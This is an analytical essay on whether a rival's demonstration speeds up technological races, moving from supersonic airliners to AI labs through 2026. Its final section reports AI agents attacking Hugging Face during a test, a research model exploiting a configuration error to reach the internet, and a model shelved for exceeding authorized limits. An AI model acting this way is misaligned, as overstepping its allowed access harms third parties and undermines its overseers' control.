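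A rival's success is not always enough to keep a technological race going. The Soviet Tu-144 supersonic airliner first flew on the last day of 1968, and Concorde followed two months later. In March 1971 the US Senate nevertheless voted 51 to 46 to stop paying for an American equivalent, and Boeing cancelled the aircraft before it had built a prototype.

Supporters of the supersonic airliner had warned of lost exports, jobs and leadership, much as others had after Sputnik, but this time they faced organized opponents. Tests over Oklahoma City in 1964 had shown how much people disliked sonic booms, which would keep the aircraft from flying fast over land. Environmental groups worried about noise and the upper atmosphere, and economists doubted that airlines could make money with it. The flights of 1969 proved that a supersonic airliner could fly, which hardly anyone had questioned, but did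 not resolve the doubts about its commercial value.

Staying out of the supersonic airliner race cost very little. Pan American gave up its options on Concorde in 1973, and only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service. Meanwhile, Boeing sold large numbers of the slower 747.

### Closeness, stakes and interests at home

| Follower, or supposed follower | Distance from the leader | What it feared losing | Interests at home |
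|---|---|---|---|
| United States after Sputnik | Months | Prestige and perhaps security | Many groups wanted more money |
| United States in the missile gap | Ahead, but believed it was behind | Its defense against a surprise attack | Air Force, contractors and the political opposition favored a build-up |
| Germany after *Dreadnought* | About three years in completed ships | Its chance of challenging Britain at sea | Navy and shipbuilders favored building |
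| Soviet Union and the shuttle | Several years | Unknown, perhaps a great deal | Military and space industry had influence, but engineers disagreed about the design |
| United States and Concorde | A few years | Airliner sales | Industry and unions faced organized opponents |

How far a country has fallen behind doesn't explain well whether it stays in a race. The Soviet Union copied a shuttle that was years ahead of its own, while the United States gave up on an airliner it could have finished. The models predict this if the stakes differ enough, and a possible attack matters far more than lost aircraft sales. A country may also leave a race because an ally will sell it a substitute. Britain faced the same Soviet missiles as the United States but cancelled its own long-range missile, Blue Streak, in 1960 for this reason.

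The effect of domestic interests is harder to separate from that of the stakes, because weapons programs have both high stakes and permanent supporters. The airliner is the only case here with strong opponents, but it also has the lowest stakes, so it can't show which mattered more. Sputnik is better evidence that politics has an effect of its own. Eisenhower and Kennedy faced the same rival, with a lead in the same kind of rocket, and chose very different budgets, though Kennedy also had to deal with Gagarin's flight and the Bay of Pigs. These cases are famous largely because somebody responded, so they provide little evidence of how often governments don't respond to a rival's feat.

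In several of these races, the response began before the rival had demonstrated anything. Soviet leaders approved their satellite because of an American press statement, Kennedy responded to an airliner that existed only on paper, and the Soviet government ordered its shuttle while the American one was still under construction. A leading country that hoped to avoid provoking a rival would have had to hide its plans as well as its tests. But the British in 1909 and the Americans in 1958 made their largest errors about rivals that concealed what they had.

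## AI from DeepMind to GPT-3

### The founding of OpenAI

A lawsuit between OpenAI co-founders Elon Musk and Sam Altman has made many of their early emails public. In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released messages, shows that Musk agreed to a more detailed version a month later.

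Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. In the compiled emails from 2015, OpenAI's founders worry about Google's money and staff but don't mention any particular result. That November, Musk objected to announcing $100 million in funding because it would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On 11 December, hours before OpenAI publicly announced its plans, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers". The founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day. OpenAI had not yet produced any research, so if Altman's information was right, DeepMind was responding to the people OpenAI had recruited.

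By February 2016, Musk was more alarmed. He thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told his colleagues to offer recruits more money. A few weeks earlier, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player of the board game Go. Musk may have been referring to AlphaGo when he wrote that DeepMind was "obviously making major progress", but he didn't name it.

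He also wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that talented people would take notice. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had written in January that OpenAI should share its research for the time being because this helped with recruitment, but should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Both men wanted to attract recruits, but rivals also see the results that impress recruits.

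The founders worried about who would control the technology as well as who would build it first. In the same February email, Musk attributed to DeepMind a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told the jury in 2026 that he had wanted a counterpoint to Google, which had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). He also traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes him as saying that Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Altman similarly testified that the founders didn't want any one person in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in any subject, according to Gold and Delouya's *There was a ‘morale boost’ when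 Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026).

The founders soon had the same fear about each other. In an email to Musk published by Tech Emails, the writers said they shared his concern that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, "could create an AGI dictatorship". But *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (Geo News, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk once demanded 90 percent of OpenAI. Musk's side accused Altman of taking over a charity. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). People suing each other are poor witnesses to their own motives, especially on which of them wanted control. The evidence that they wanted to keep AI out of Google's hands is stronger, because that wish already appears in the emails from 2015.

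Altman also testified that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google was so far ahead. Musk may have become discouraged. He insisted that OpenAI raise "billions" to be relevant compared with Google, according to emails that OpenAI published and Fortune (2024) described. In another email, he wrote that OpenAI wasn't a "serious counterweight" to DeepMind. He left the board in 2018, while the others stayed despite facing the same gap. But according to Altman, Musk had also failed to get the control he wanted, so we can't tell how much the gap contributed to his departure.

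The founding of OpenAI was a response to DeepMind more than to the technology. Altman's stated reason for starting a rival would not have applied if a university group with no wish to dominate anyone had been making the same progress. He also assumed that AI was coming anyway, so a second laboratory would change who built it first, but it could also change how soon it was built. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that creating OpenAI may have sped up the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Musk, who by then owned a competing company, did not estimate how much it had sped up the race.

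### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the best player in the world, in a match that Chinese authorities barred from live broadcast. On 20 July China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017) cited the New York Times's view that the defeats had given China a "Sputnik moment".

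The direct evidence for this came from two professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, they told the Times anonymously that the defeats had played a role. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google's business in China, made the comparison to Sputnik famous in a 2018 book, which TVO excerpted as *China's Sputnik moment*. Lee was more careful than many people who repeat the comparison. He wrote that the excitement in China didn't quite rival the American reaction to Sputnik, and he placed it after the 2016 match, not the 2017 one.

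The dates support him on the second point. Ke Jie lost his last game less than eight weeks before the State Council issued its plan, which is very little time to write a document that needs the agreement of many ministries. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) lists official documents showing that the government had already been including AI in its plans for two years. The table shows some of these documents alongside the matches and two American reports.

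| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | "Made in China 2025" plan, covering robotics and semiconductors |
| July 2015 | "Internet Plus" plan, which includes AI services and support for leading AI companies |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Three-year action plan for Internet Plus and AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes a report on the future of AI and a research strategy |
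| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | National AI plan |

Some of the plan's content also predates Ke Jie's match. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) proposed that China develop a new stage of AI based on big data, crowd intelligence, combinations of different media, hybrids of human and machine intelligence, and autonomous systems. The national plan includes nearly the same list, also under the name "AI 2.0". The engineer Pan Yunhe, who wrote the paper, later became head of the plan's advisory committee. But the paper came out in the same year as Lee Sedol's defeat, so it doesn't rule out an effect of that earlier match.

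*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains the plan without mentioning Go. Creemers traces it to a tradition of central planning and to problems at home, such as the cost of healthcare for an aging population. Triolo and Webster see the science ministry's interests behind it, because the ministry was losing influence and could attach its other programs to AI. Officials in Washington had similarly used the alarm over Sputnik to fund projects they already wanted. Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba had also invested heavily in AI well before the plan, which is why Triolo and Goodrich describe the government as riding a wave.

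The American reports of October 2016 may have mattered too. Like the 1955 satellite announcement that Korolev used to win over the Soviet leaders, they described what the United States intended to do rather than what it could already do. They appeared nine months before the Chinese plan, which left enough time to respond. Chinese planners very probably read them, but we can't tell from the timing whether they changed anything, and Creemers and colleagues don't mention them.

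AlphaGo most likely helped people who already wanted a national AI policy get a larger one, or get it sooner, though no one seems to have estimated how much sooner. The decision to stop the live broadcast suggests that officials cared about the embarrassment. A plan on this scale also needed support from politicians who might never have read a research paper but could understand a lost game of Go.

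The plan in turn alarmed Americans. Axios ran the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.", and Triolo and Goodrich complain of unfounded reports that China had already overtaken the United States. As in the missile gap, some observers mistook a rival's ambitions for achievements. The plan itself acknowledged that China had produced no major original results in AI and was far behind in the necessary chips.

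### How early GPT-3 was

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on 28 May 2020. The best attempt to measure a demonstration effect in AI is Ben Cottier's study of GPT-3 at Rethink Priorities. Cottier compiled case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, questioned researchers who had worked on such models, and examined how much computing power developers had been using to train theirs.

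Cottier first asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3 if they had known only what was public just before it appeared. He used three methods and took a weighted average of their results.

| Method | Expected delay after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper range of that trend | 2 months | 50% |
| Opinion of one researcher | 12 months | 20% |

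For the first method, he extended several trend lines until they reached the compute used for GPT-3. That happened between 9 and 75 months after the model's publication, depending on the data he included. But a trend through typical models understates what the most ambitious developer will do. For the second method, he noted that models using ten times the compute predicted by the trend were fairly common, so he looked for the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which was late July 2020. The third figure comes from a researcher who said that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories in its direction about a year early.

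The weighted average is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9, so Cottier concludes that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. That interval looks too narrow, since two of the three methods give answers outside it. Cottier says it should probably be wider, because the first two methods use the same data. Swapping the weights of the first two methods would raise the estimate to between 15 and 16 months.

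Cottier thinks GPT-3 came early mainly because OpenAI was willing to spend so much on compute. Other developers could have made the same bet but hadn't. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million and the whole project, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, $49 million.

### How much it hurried Google and DeepMind

A model that arrives 11 months early may speed up rivals' models by less than that, because rivals may ignore it or already be building their own. Cottier started from the 11 months to estimate GPT-3's effect on rivals, then adjusted by judgment. He lowered the figure partly because interest in large language models had been growing since 2018, and partly because Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise. He also widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what Google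 and DeepMind had planned. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up their work on scaling language models by six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months.

DeepMind finished training Gopher, its first model similar to GPT-3, in December 2020. Cottier's best guess is that without GPT-3, it would have finished around June 2021. His interval runs from January 2021 to June 2022, so GPT-3 might have sped DeepMind up by anywhere from about a month to a year and a half.

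Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher and the last-named author of the Gopher paper, gives the most direct testimony. He told Cottier that people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, because they wanted to use them in AI safety research. But he said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". This suggests that the news increased support for the project inside DeepMind, though Irving didn't say by how much.

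Even this small amount of evidence is not fully independent. Cottier uses the researcher's remark about a lead of "about a year" twice, as one of the three estimates of how early GPT-3 was and as evidence that it hurried rivals. He also couldn't separate the effects of the paper, the publicity that followed and what insiders already knew. He guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publication. Researchers at competing laboratories talk to one another and change jobs. If DeepMind's managers had heard about the model privately, part of the six months would have happened without any public demonstration.

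Cottier doubts that other developers were having the same idea at the same time as OpenAI, because nobody else announced a comparable model until the South Korean company Naver did a year later, and a year is more than enough time to start and finish one. But publication dates are unreliable evidence, because developers can delay announcing their models, as DeepMind did for a long time with Gopher. A rival that had been about to publish in June 2020 might also have held its paper back to produce something newer.

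### When people noticed

OpenAI tried not to attract attention to GPT-3. It published the paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its important results, and worded it to avoid hype. A senior employee later said that the company had delayed the paper for months, partly out of concern about speeding up the development of AGI, but had worried throughout that somebody else would publish first. OpenAI feared falling behind even though, as far as anyone knows, no rival had a comparable model ready.

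For more than six weeks after publication, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak. They rose sharply after 11 July, as people with early access began to post examples of what the model could do, and peaked in the week of 19 July. Toby Shevlane, a researcher whose figures Cottier uses, found that tweets mentioning GPT-3 rose from almost none on 12 July to about 900 every three hours around 20 July. The most popular tweets showed the model writing working code.

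The paper already contained the test scores, the model's size and much of the method. The users' examples were less systematic, but they showed what the model might be good for, and even a sponsor who would never have read the paper could understand them.

This is partly why Cottier ranks publicity first among the things that accelerated the spread of such models. Yet he is very uncertain whether it strongly influenced the plans of any leading developer. Google's and DeepMind's researchers didn't need Twitter to learn about a paper in their own field. The publicity could still have mattered to their managers. Irving's remark about an organizational push is consistent with that, but he may have been referring only to the paper.

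### Wanting a model and being able to train one

Unlike most others, Google and DeepMind could afford to act on the news. In Cottier's cases, the main obstacle for followers was getting enough compute, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train very large models. He estimates that compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries in a typical project, though the true ratio could be from 3 to 81.

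EleutherAI, an independent research collective, shows how far a motivated group could get without money. Its members set out to replicate GPT-3 in 2020. They copied many of their training settings from OpenAI's paper, which Cottier guesses saved them about two weeks. Google let them use some of its chips for free, but they needed more, and the cloud company CoreWeave then gave them access to more. By February 2022 they had a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, one of its main developers, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skills to build a full-sized model. Cottier thinks that is too optimistic because the team never got to try.

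Meta completed the first successful replication, OPT-175B, in the spring of 2022, almost two years after OpenAI's paper. It also paid far less.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute for the whole project | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates, and the first column is especially rough, with an interval of $15 million to $130 million for the whole of GPT-3. Newer chips, up to six times as efficient, explain part of the saving. Free software also helped, especially a program from the chipmaker Nvidia for training large models. Waiting two years cut the cost by almost nine-tenths, so a follower with no urgent fear of being late had a good reason not to hurry. Still, $6 million was more than most universities could spend on one model. Cottier is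 85 percent confident that no academic group, very small company or state laboratory had built such a model on its own by the second half of 2022.

Researchers without enough compute could still build a large model if they found a sponsor that wanted it too. The French government gave an international group of researchers computer time worth about €3 million to train BLOOM, a model of similar size to GPT-3 that anyone could download. Meta's researchers and the BLOOM team gave much the same reason for their projects, which was that outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's own service and so couldn't study how it worked. Both groups wanted a powerful technology to be available beyond a few companies, as OpenAI's founders had in 2015, before OpenAI became one of those companies. They were not trying to overtake OpenAI, and by 2022 Google and DeepMind already had better models.

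## AI from ChatGPT to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. The number of people who wanted to use it was a surprise, but it taught researchers at other laboratories little about what was technically possible, because it ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finished training months earlier. Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, which it had presented in May 2021 but let few outsiders try.

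### Google's code red

Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to deal with the threat to its search engine. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned more than 20 new AI products that year and a faster internal review of their risks. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT appeared.

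On the day of the announcement, Google ran an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. When Reuters pointed out the error two days later, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value.

The reported code red is stronger evidence than the dates alone that Google released Bard in response to ChatGPT. But Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, so Google mostly hurried the release of something it already had. Its managers had held back partly because they thought false answers would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. After ChatGPT's release, they saw that holding back was risky too. It is harder to judge whether ChatGPT also sped up development. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind,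 and Pichai said this would speed up their work. The combined lab released its Gemini models that December, but nobody outside Google knows when they would have come out without ChatGPT.

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, the day after Google announced Bard. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, so Microsoft was not caught by surprise. It wanted Google to respond. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". Google earned most of its money from search advertising, while Microsoft had a small share of that market and little to lose if search became less profitable. In the patent-race models, a leader shows its progress to make a follower give up, but Microsoft had reason to show its product even if Google responded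 by spending more.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It worried that even demonstrating a powerful model, without publishing the method, could speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

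Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude can't have postponed the public rush into chatbots by more than about eight months, the time from early spring to ChatGPT's launch at the end of November 2022. Claude may have influenced OpenAI anyway. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders launched ChatGPT when they did partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, they knew about the rival product but didn't know, or didn't trust, that Anthropic would hold it back. Anthropic publicly explained why it had held Claude back only after the race had begun.

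In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University compared the choices made by OpenAI and Anthropic. They focused on costly signals, which are statements or actions that others can believe because the sender would lose something by being insincere. They thought Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more credible by giving up early revenue, and had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. OpenAI had also tried to signal caution by publishing a long account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it.

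Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman complained to her that the paper was damaging to the company. The paper's comparison is persuasive about the downsides of the two decisions and how they looked to others. But it can't show that Anthropic's example made anyone else more careful, and Google was rushing to release Bard when Anthropic explained its decision.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, its app was the top free download in Apple's US store, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, the largest one-day loss of any company until then. Investors were alarmed that DeepSeek seemed to need so few chips, but the figure behind their alarm, less than $6 million for the final training run of R1's base model, had been public since December. As with GPT-3, the strongest reaction came when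 ordinary users noticed the technology, weeks after specialists could have read about it.

Altman called R1 impressive that Monday and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released a small reasoning model, o3-mini. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 was out, that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, so R1 can't have hurried it much. OpenAI may have brought other products forward, but it didn't publish the dates it had planned. R1 probably had more effect on how openly OpenAI released its models than on when it released them. Altman said at the end of January that OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about openness, and in August it released its first language models since 2019 that anyone could download and run.

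At Meta, which also gave its models away, managers set up four "war rooms" to study DeepSeek's methods, according to The Information. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. On 21 January, before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek, he had announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Soon after R1's release, officials discussed tighter limits on Nvidia's sales to China, and they imposed them in April. The Biden administration had already considered such limits, and R1 gave their existing supporters a better argument.

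Investors feared that cheap models would make the American companies' data centers unnecessary. The companies didn't act as though they agreed.

| Company | Spending plan | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion, year to June 2025 | 3 January, and kept after R1 |
| Meta | $60–65 billion for 2025 | 24 January, raised to $64–72 billion in April |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion for 2025 | 4 February |
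| Amazon | About $100 billion for 2025 | 6 February |

The table rules out a general cut in spending, but it doesn't show that R1 made any company spend more. Microsoft's figure came before R1, and Meta's came before the crash. Alphabet and Amazon planned large increases over 2024, but both said demand for their computing services already exceeded what they could supply. The plans also cover much more than training new models, and data centers take years to arrange.

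### OpenAI's own code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on many tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. On 1 December Altman sent his staff a memo declaring a code red. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" of work to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after the model it replaced.

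Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, denied that OpenAI had built GPT-5.2 in reply to Gemini 3. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that she told reporters the company had worked on the model "for many months" and that the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its timing. Outside testers had been using the model for several weeks, so Kahn infers that it was complete before the code red memo. OpenAI may still have finished it after the release of Gemini 3, which came out only 23 days before GPT-5.2.

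Warren's reporting in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* contradicts Simo about the date. Warren's sources said that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but moved the date forward because of its competitors, and that the model was ready. If the sources were right, OpenAI launched at most 20 days early, since the original date was also in December. Warren's version seems more likely, because OpenAI had an obvious reason to deny that it was scrambling. Either way, the news from Google could have changed only the last stage of work on GPT-5.2.

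The memo may have had more effect on what OpenAI did next. Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told teams to pause work on the video app Sora and on the company's quest for AGI. If the report is right, fear of falling behind temporarily moved effort from the most ambitious research to ChatGPT, whose income, Keegan notes, OpenAI needed to meet $1.4 trillion of commitments.

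The code red was also less unusual than it sounded. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared several before to get everyone working on one thing. According to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, Altman said within days that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and he expected to end the code red by January.

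### Anthropic's promise to delay

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous models. The company had pledged to halt work on a model, or withhold it, if it couldn't guarantee proper safety measures in advance. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now promised to delay a potentially catastrophic model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

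Murgia writes in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* that Anthropic explained the change by citing pressure from competitors and its loss of faith in promises that only one developer makes. Anthropic didn't attribute the change to any particular release by a rival, so it was responding to the general state of the race. The change is still good evidence that fear of falling behind affects safety decisions, because the company wrote the condition into its own rules, where it was bound to attract criticism.

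The new rule resembles the behavior of the stronger team in *Racing to the Precipice*, which can be only as careful as its lead allows. It also matches what Anthropic did with the first Claude, which it held back while it was ahead and released once others had caught up. Under the rule, a rival's demonstration can end a delay. Suppose Anthropic is holding back a dangerous model because it believes it is six months ahead, and another company then shows one just as capable. The rule no longer requires Anthropic to wait, even though its own model is still just as dangerous. Anthropic could also end a delay without any demonstration if it overestimates what a secretive rival has.

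A dispute with the Defense Department at about the same time showed why a company might lose faith in holding back alone. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the department cut its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns and had negotiated its own safeguards, but the military still had another supplier. Anthropic did benefit commercially to some extent from its restraint, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

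### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic again withheld a model from the public. Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic shared it only with selected partners. In 2022 the company had tried to avoid showing rivals that a better chatbot was possible, but this time the model's abilities were widely publicized.

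OpenAI offered a similar product a month later. ice-ice-bear (2026), a technology blog, describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for people defending critical infrastructure, with fewer of the refusals that stop ordinary users from getting help with hacking. The timing suggests a response to Mythos, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. GPT-5.5-Cyber gave trusted users more freedom with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released in April, so it is poor evidence that Mythos sped up OpenAI's research.

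Mythos may even have slowed some releases by attracting the government's attention. Before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July, Altman told staff, according to The Information, that the federal government had asked for a staggered release and would approve each customer during the preview. By then officials had begun to scrutinize Mythos. If Anthropic had said nothing about that model, they would probably have worried less about GPT-5.6, though they might have asked for the same precautions because of its own abilities.

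OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It was the first model OpenAI classed as "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares the restricted launch to that of Mythos and describes OpenAI as striving to regain the initiative. Yet Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests. It did so even though, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals.

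Chinese developers launched models throughout this period, but any one launch is hard to connect to Mythos or Astra. Ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, the month Astra came out, according to a Nikkei count cited by NDTV. At that rate, even if launches were timed at random, there would be a 98 percent chance of at least one in the week after Astra's, so a Chinese launch that week would be almost no evidence of a response to Astra.

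Restricted access to Mythos may have made it harder for Chinese developers to follow. American companies have repeatedly accused them of distilling American models, which is hard to do with a model they aren't allowed to use. During the months when only Anthropic's partners had Mythos, most rivals could learn little more from it than that such a model was possible.

### A rumor about mathematics

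The clearest link between news of a rival and a developer's effort comes from a case in which the rival hadn't yet shown anything. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's AI produced a proof that it can in a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

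OpenAI writes that on 1 September it heard a rumor that two Millennium Problems had been solved. The rumor and a large improvement in a new model, which it had been training since 28 August, "inspired" it to set AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Problems and a few others. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium Problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the whole effort would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

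The rumor concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, but they had solved a version of the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. They had worked together for almost a year with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, privately rather than on an Anthropic project. OpenAI learned what they had solved only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Korolev had similarly redesigned his satellite in 1956 after hearing of an American launch attempt that never took place.

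Buckmaster disputes part of OpenAI's account. According to Scientific American, he says OpenAI seems to have already had a team on the problem, and alleges that it turned to flows with an outside force, a neglected approach, after hearing about his work. OpenAI replies that it gave separate groups of agents every version of the problem, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from what either side has published. In both accounts, though, news of the pair's work influenced what OpenAI did that week.

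OpenAI says it was responding to a rumor, and it had little reason to invent this, since the admission weakened its claim to have succeeded independently. It is much harder to say how long OpenAI would have waited otherwise. It had a new model that was exceptionally good at mathematics and would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, perhaps only a few weeks later. The model was in training before the rumor arrived, so the rumor accelerated a use of AI, not its development.

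This rumor combined news about the technology with news about a rival. Even a report that an unknown professor had used AI to solve a Millennium Problem would have suggested that the other problems were worth trying. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to show off its latest model. A chance to upstage Anthropic would have made this more attractive. But OpenAI also offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a joint announcement that recognized their priority, which suggests it didn't simply want to beat them.

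Willison writes that in computer security, a rumor of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents searching for it, and he wonders whether the same is now true of mathematics. Knowing that a result exists has always helped people decide where to look, but mathematicians used to need months or years to follow up. If a well-funded company can do so in four days, the first team may lose its lead before it finishes writing its paper.

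### The pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI had slowed its own research weeks before this effort. In July 2026, its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

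OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring its agents would also add about 20 percent to the computing needed to run them. With a fixed supply of chips, that would leave about a sixth less computing for the agents' work. Some research continued during the pause. But OpenAI accepted these burdens when no rival had publicly agreed to slow down in return and commentators thought it was falling behind.

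A second pause followed on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days but kept releasing finished ones. According to OpenAI's list of releases, GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. Customers could have thought the company was speeding up.

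Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Shelving the model is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying it would be, since OpenAI had already paid to develop it and gave up whatever revenue it would have earned.

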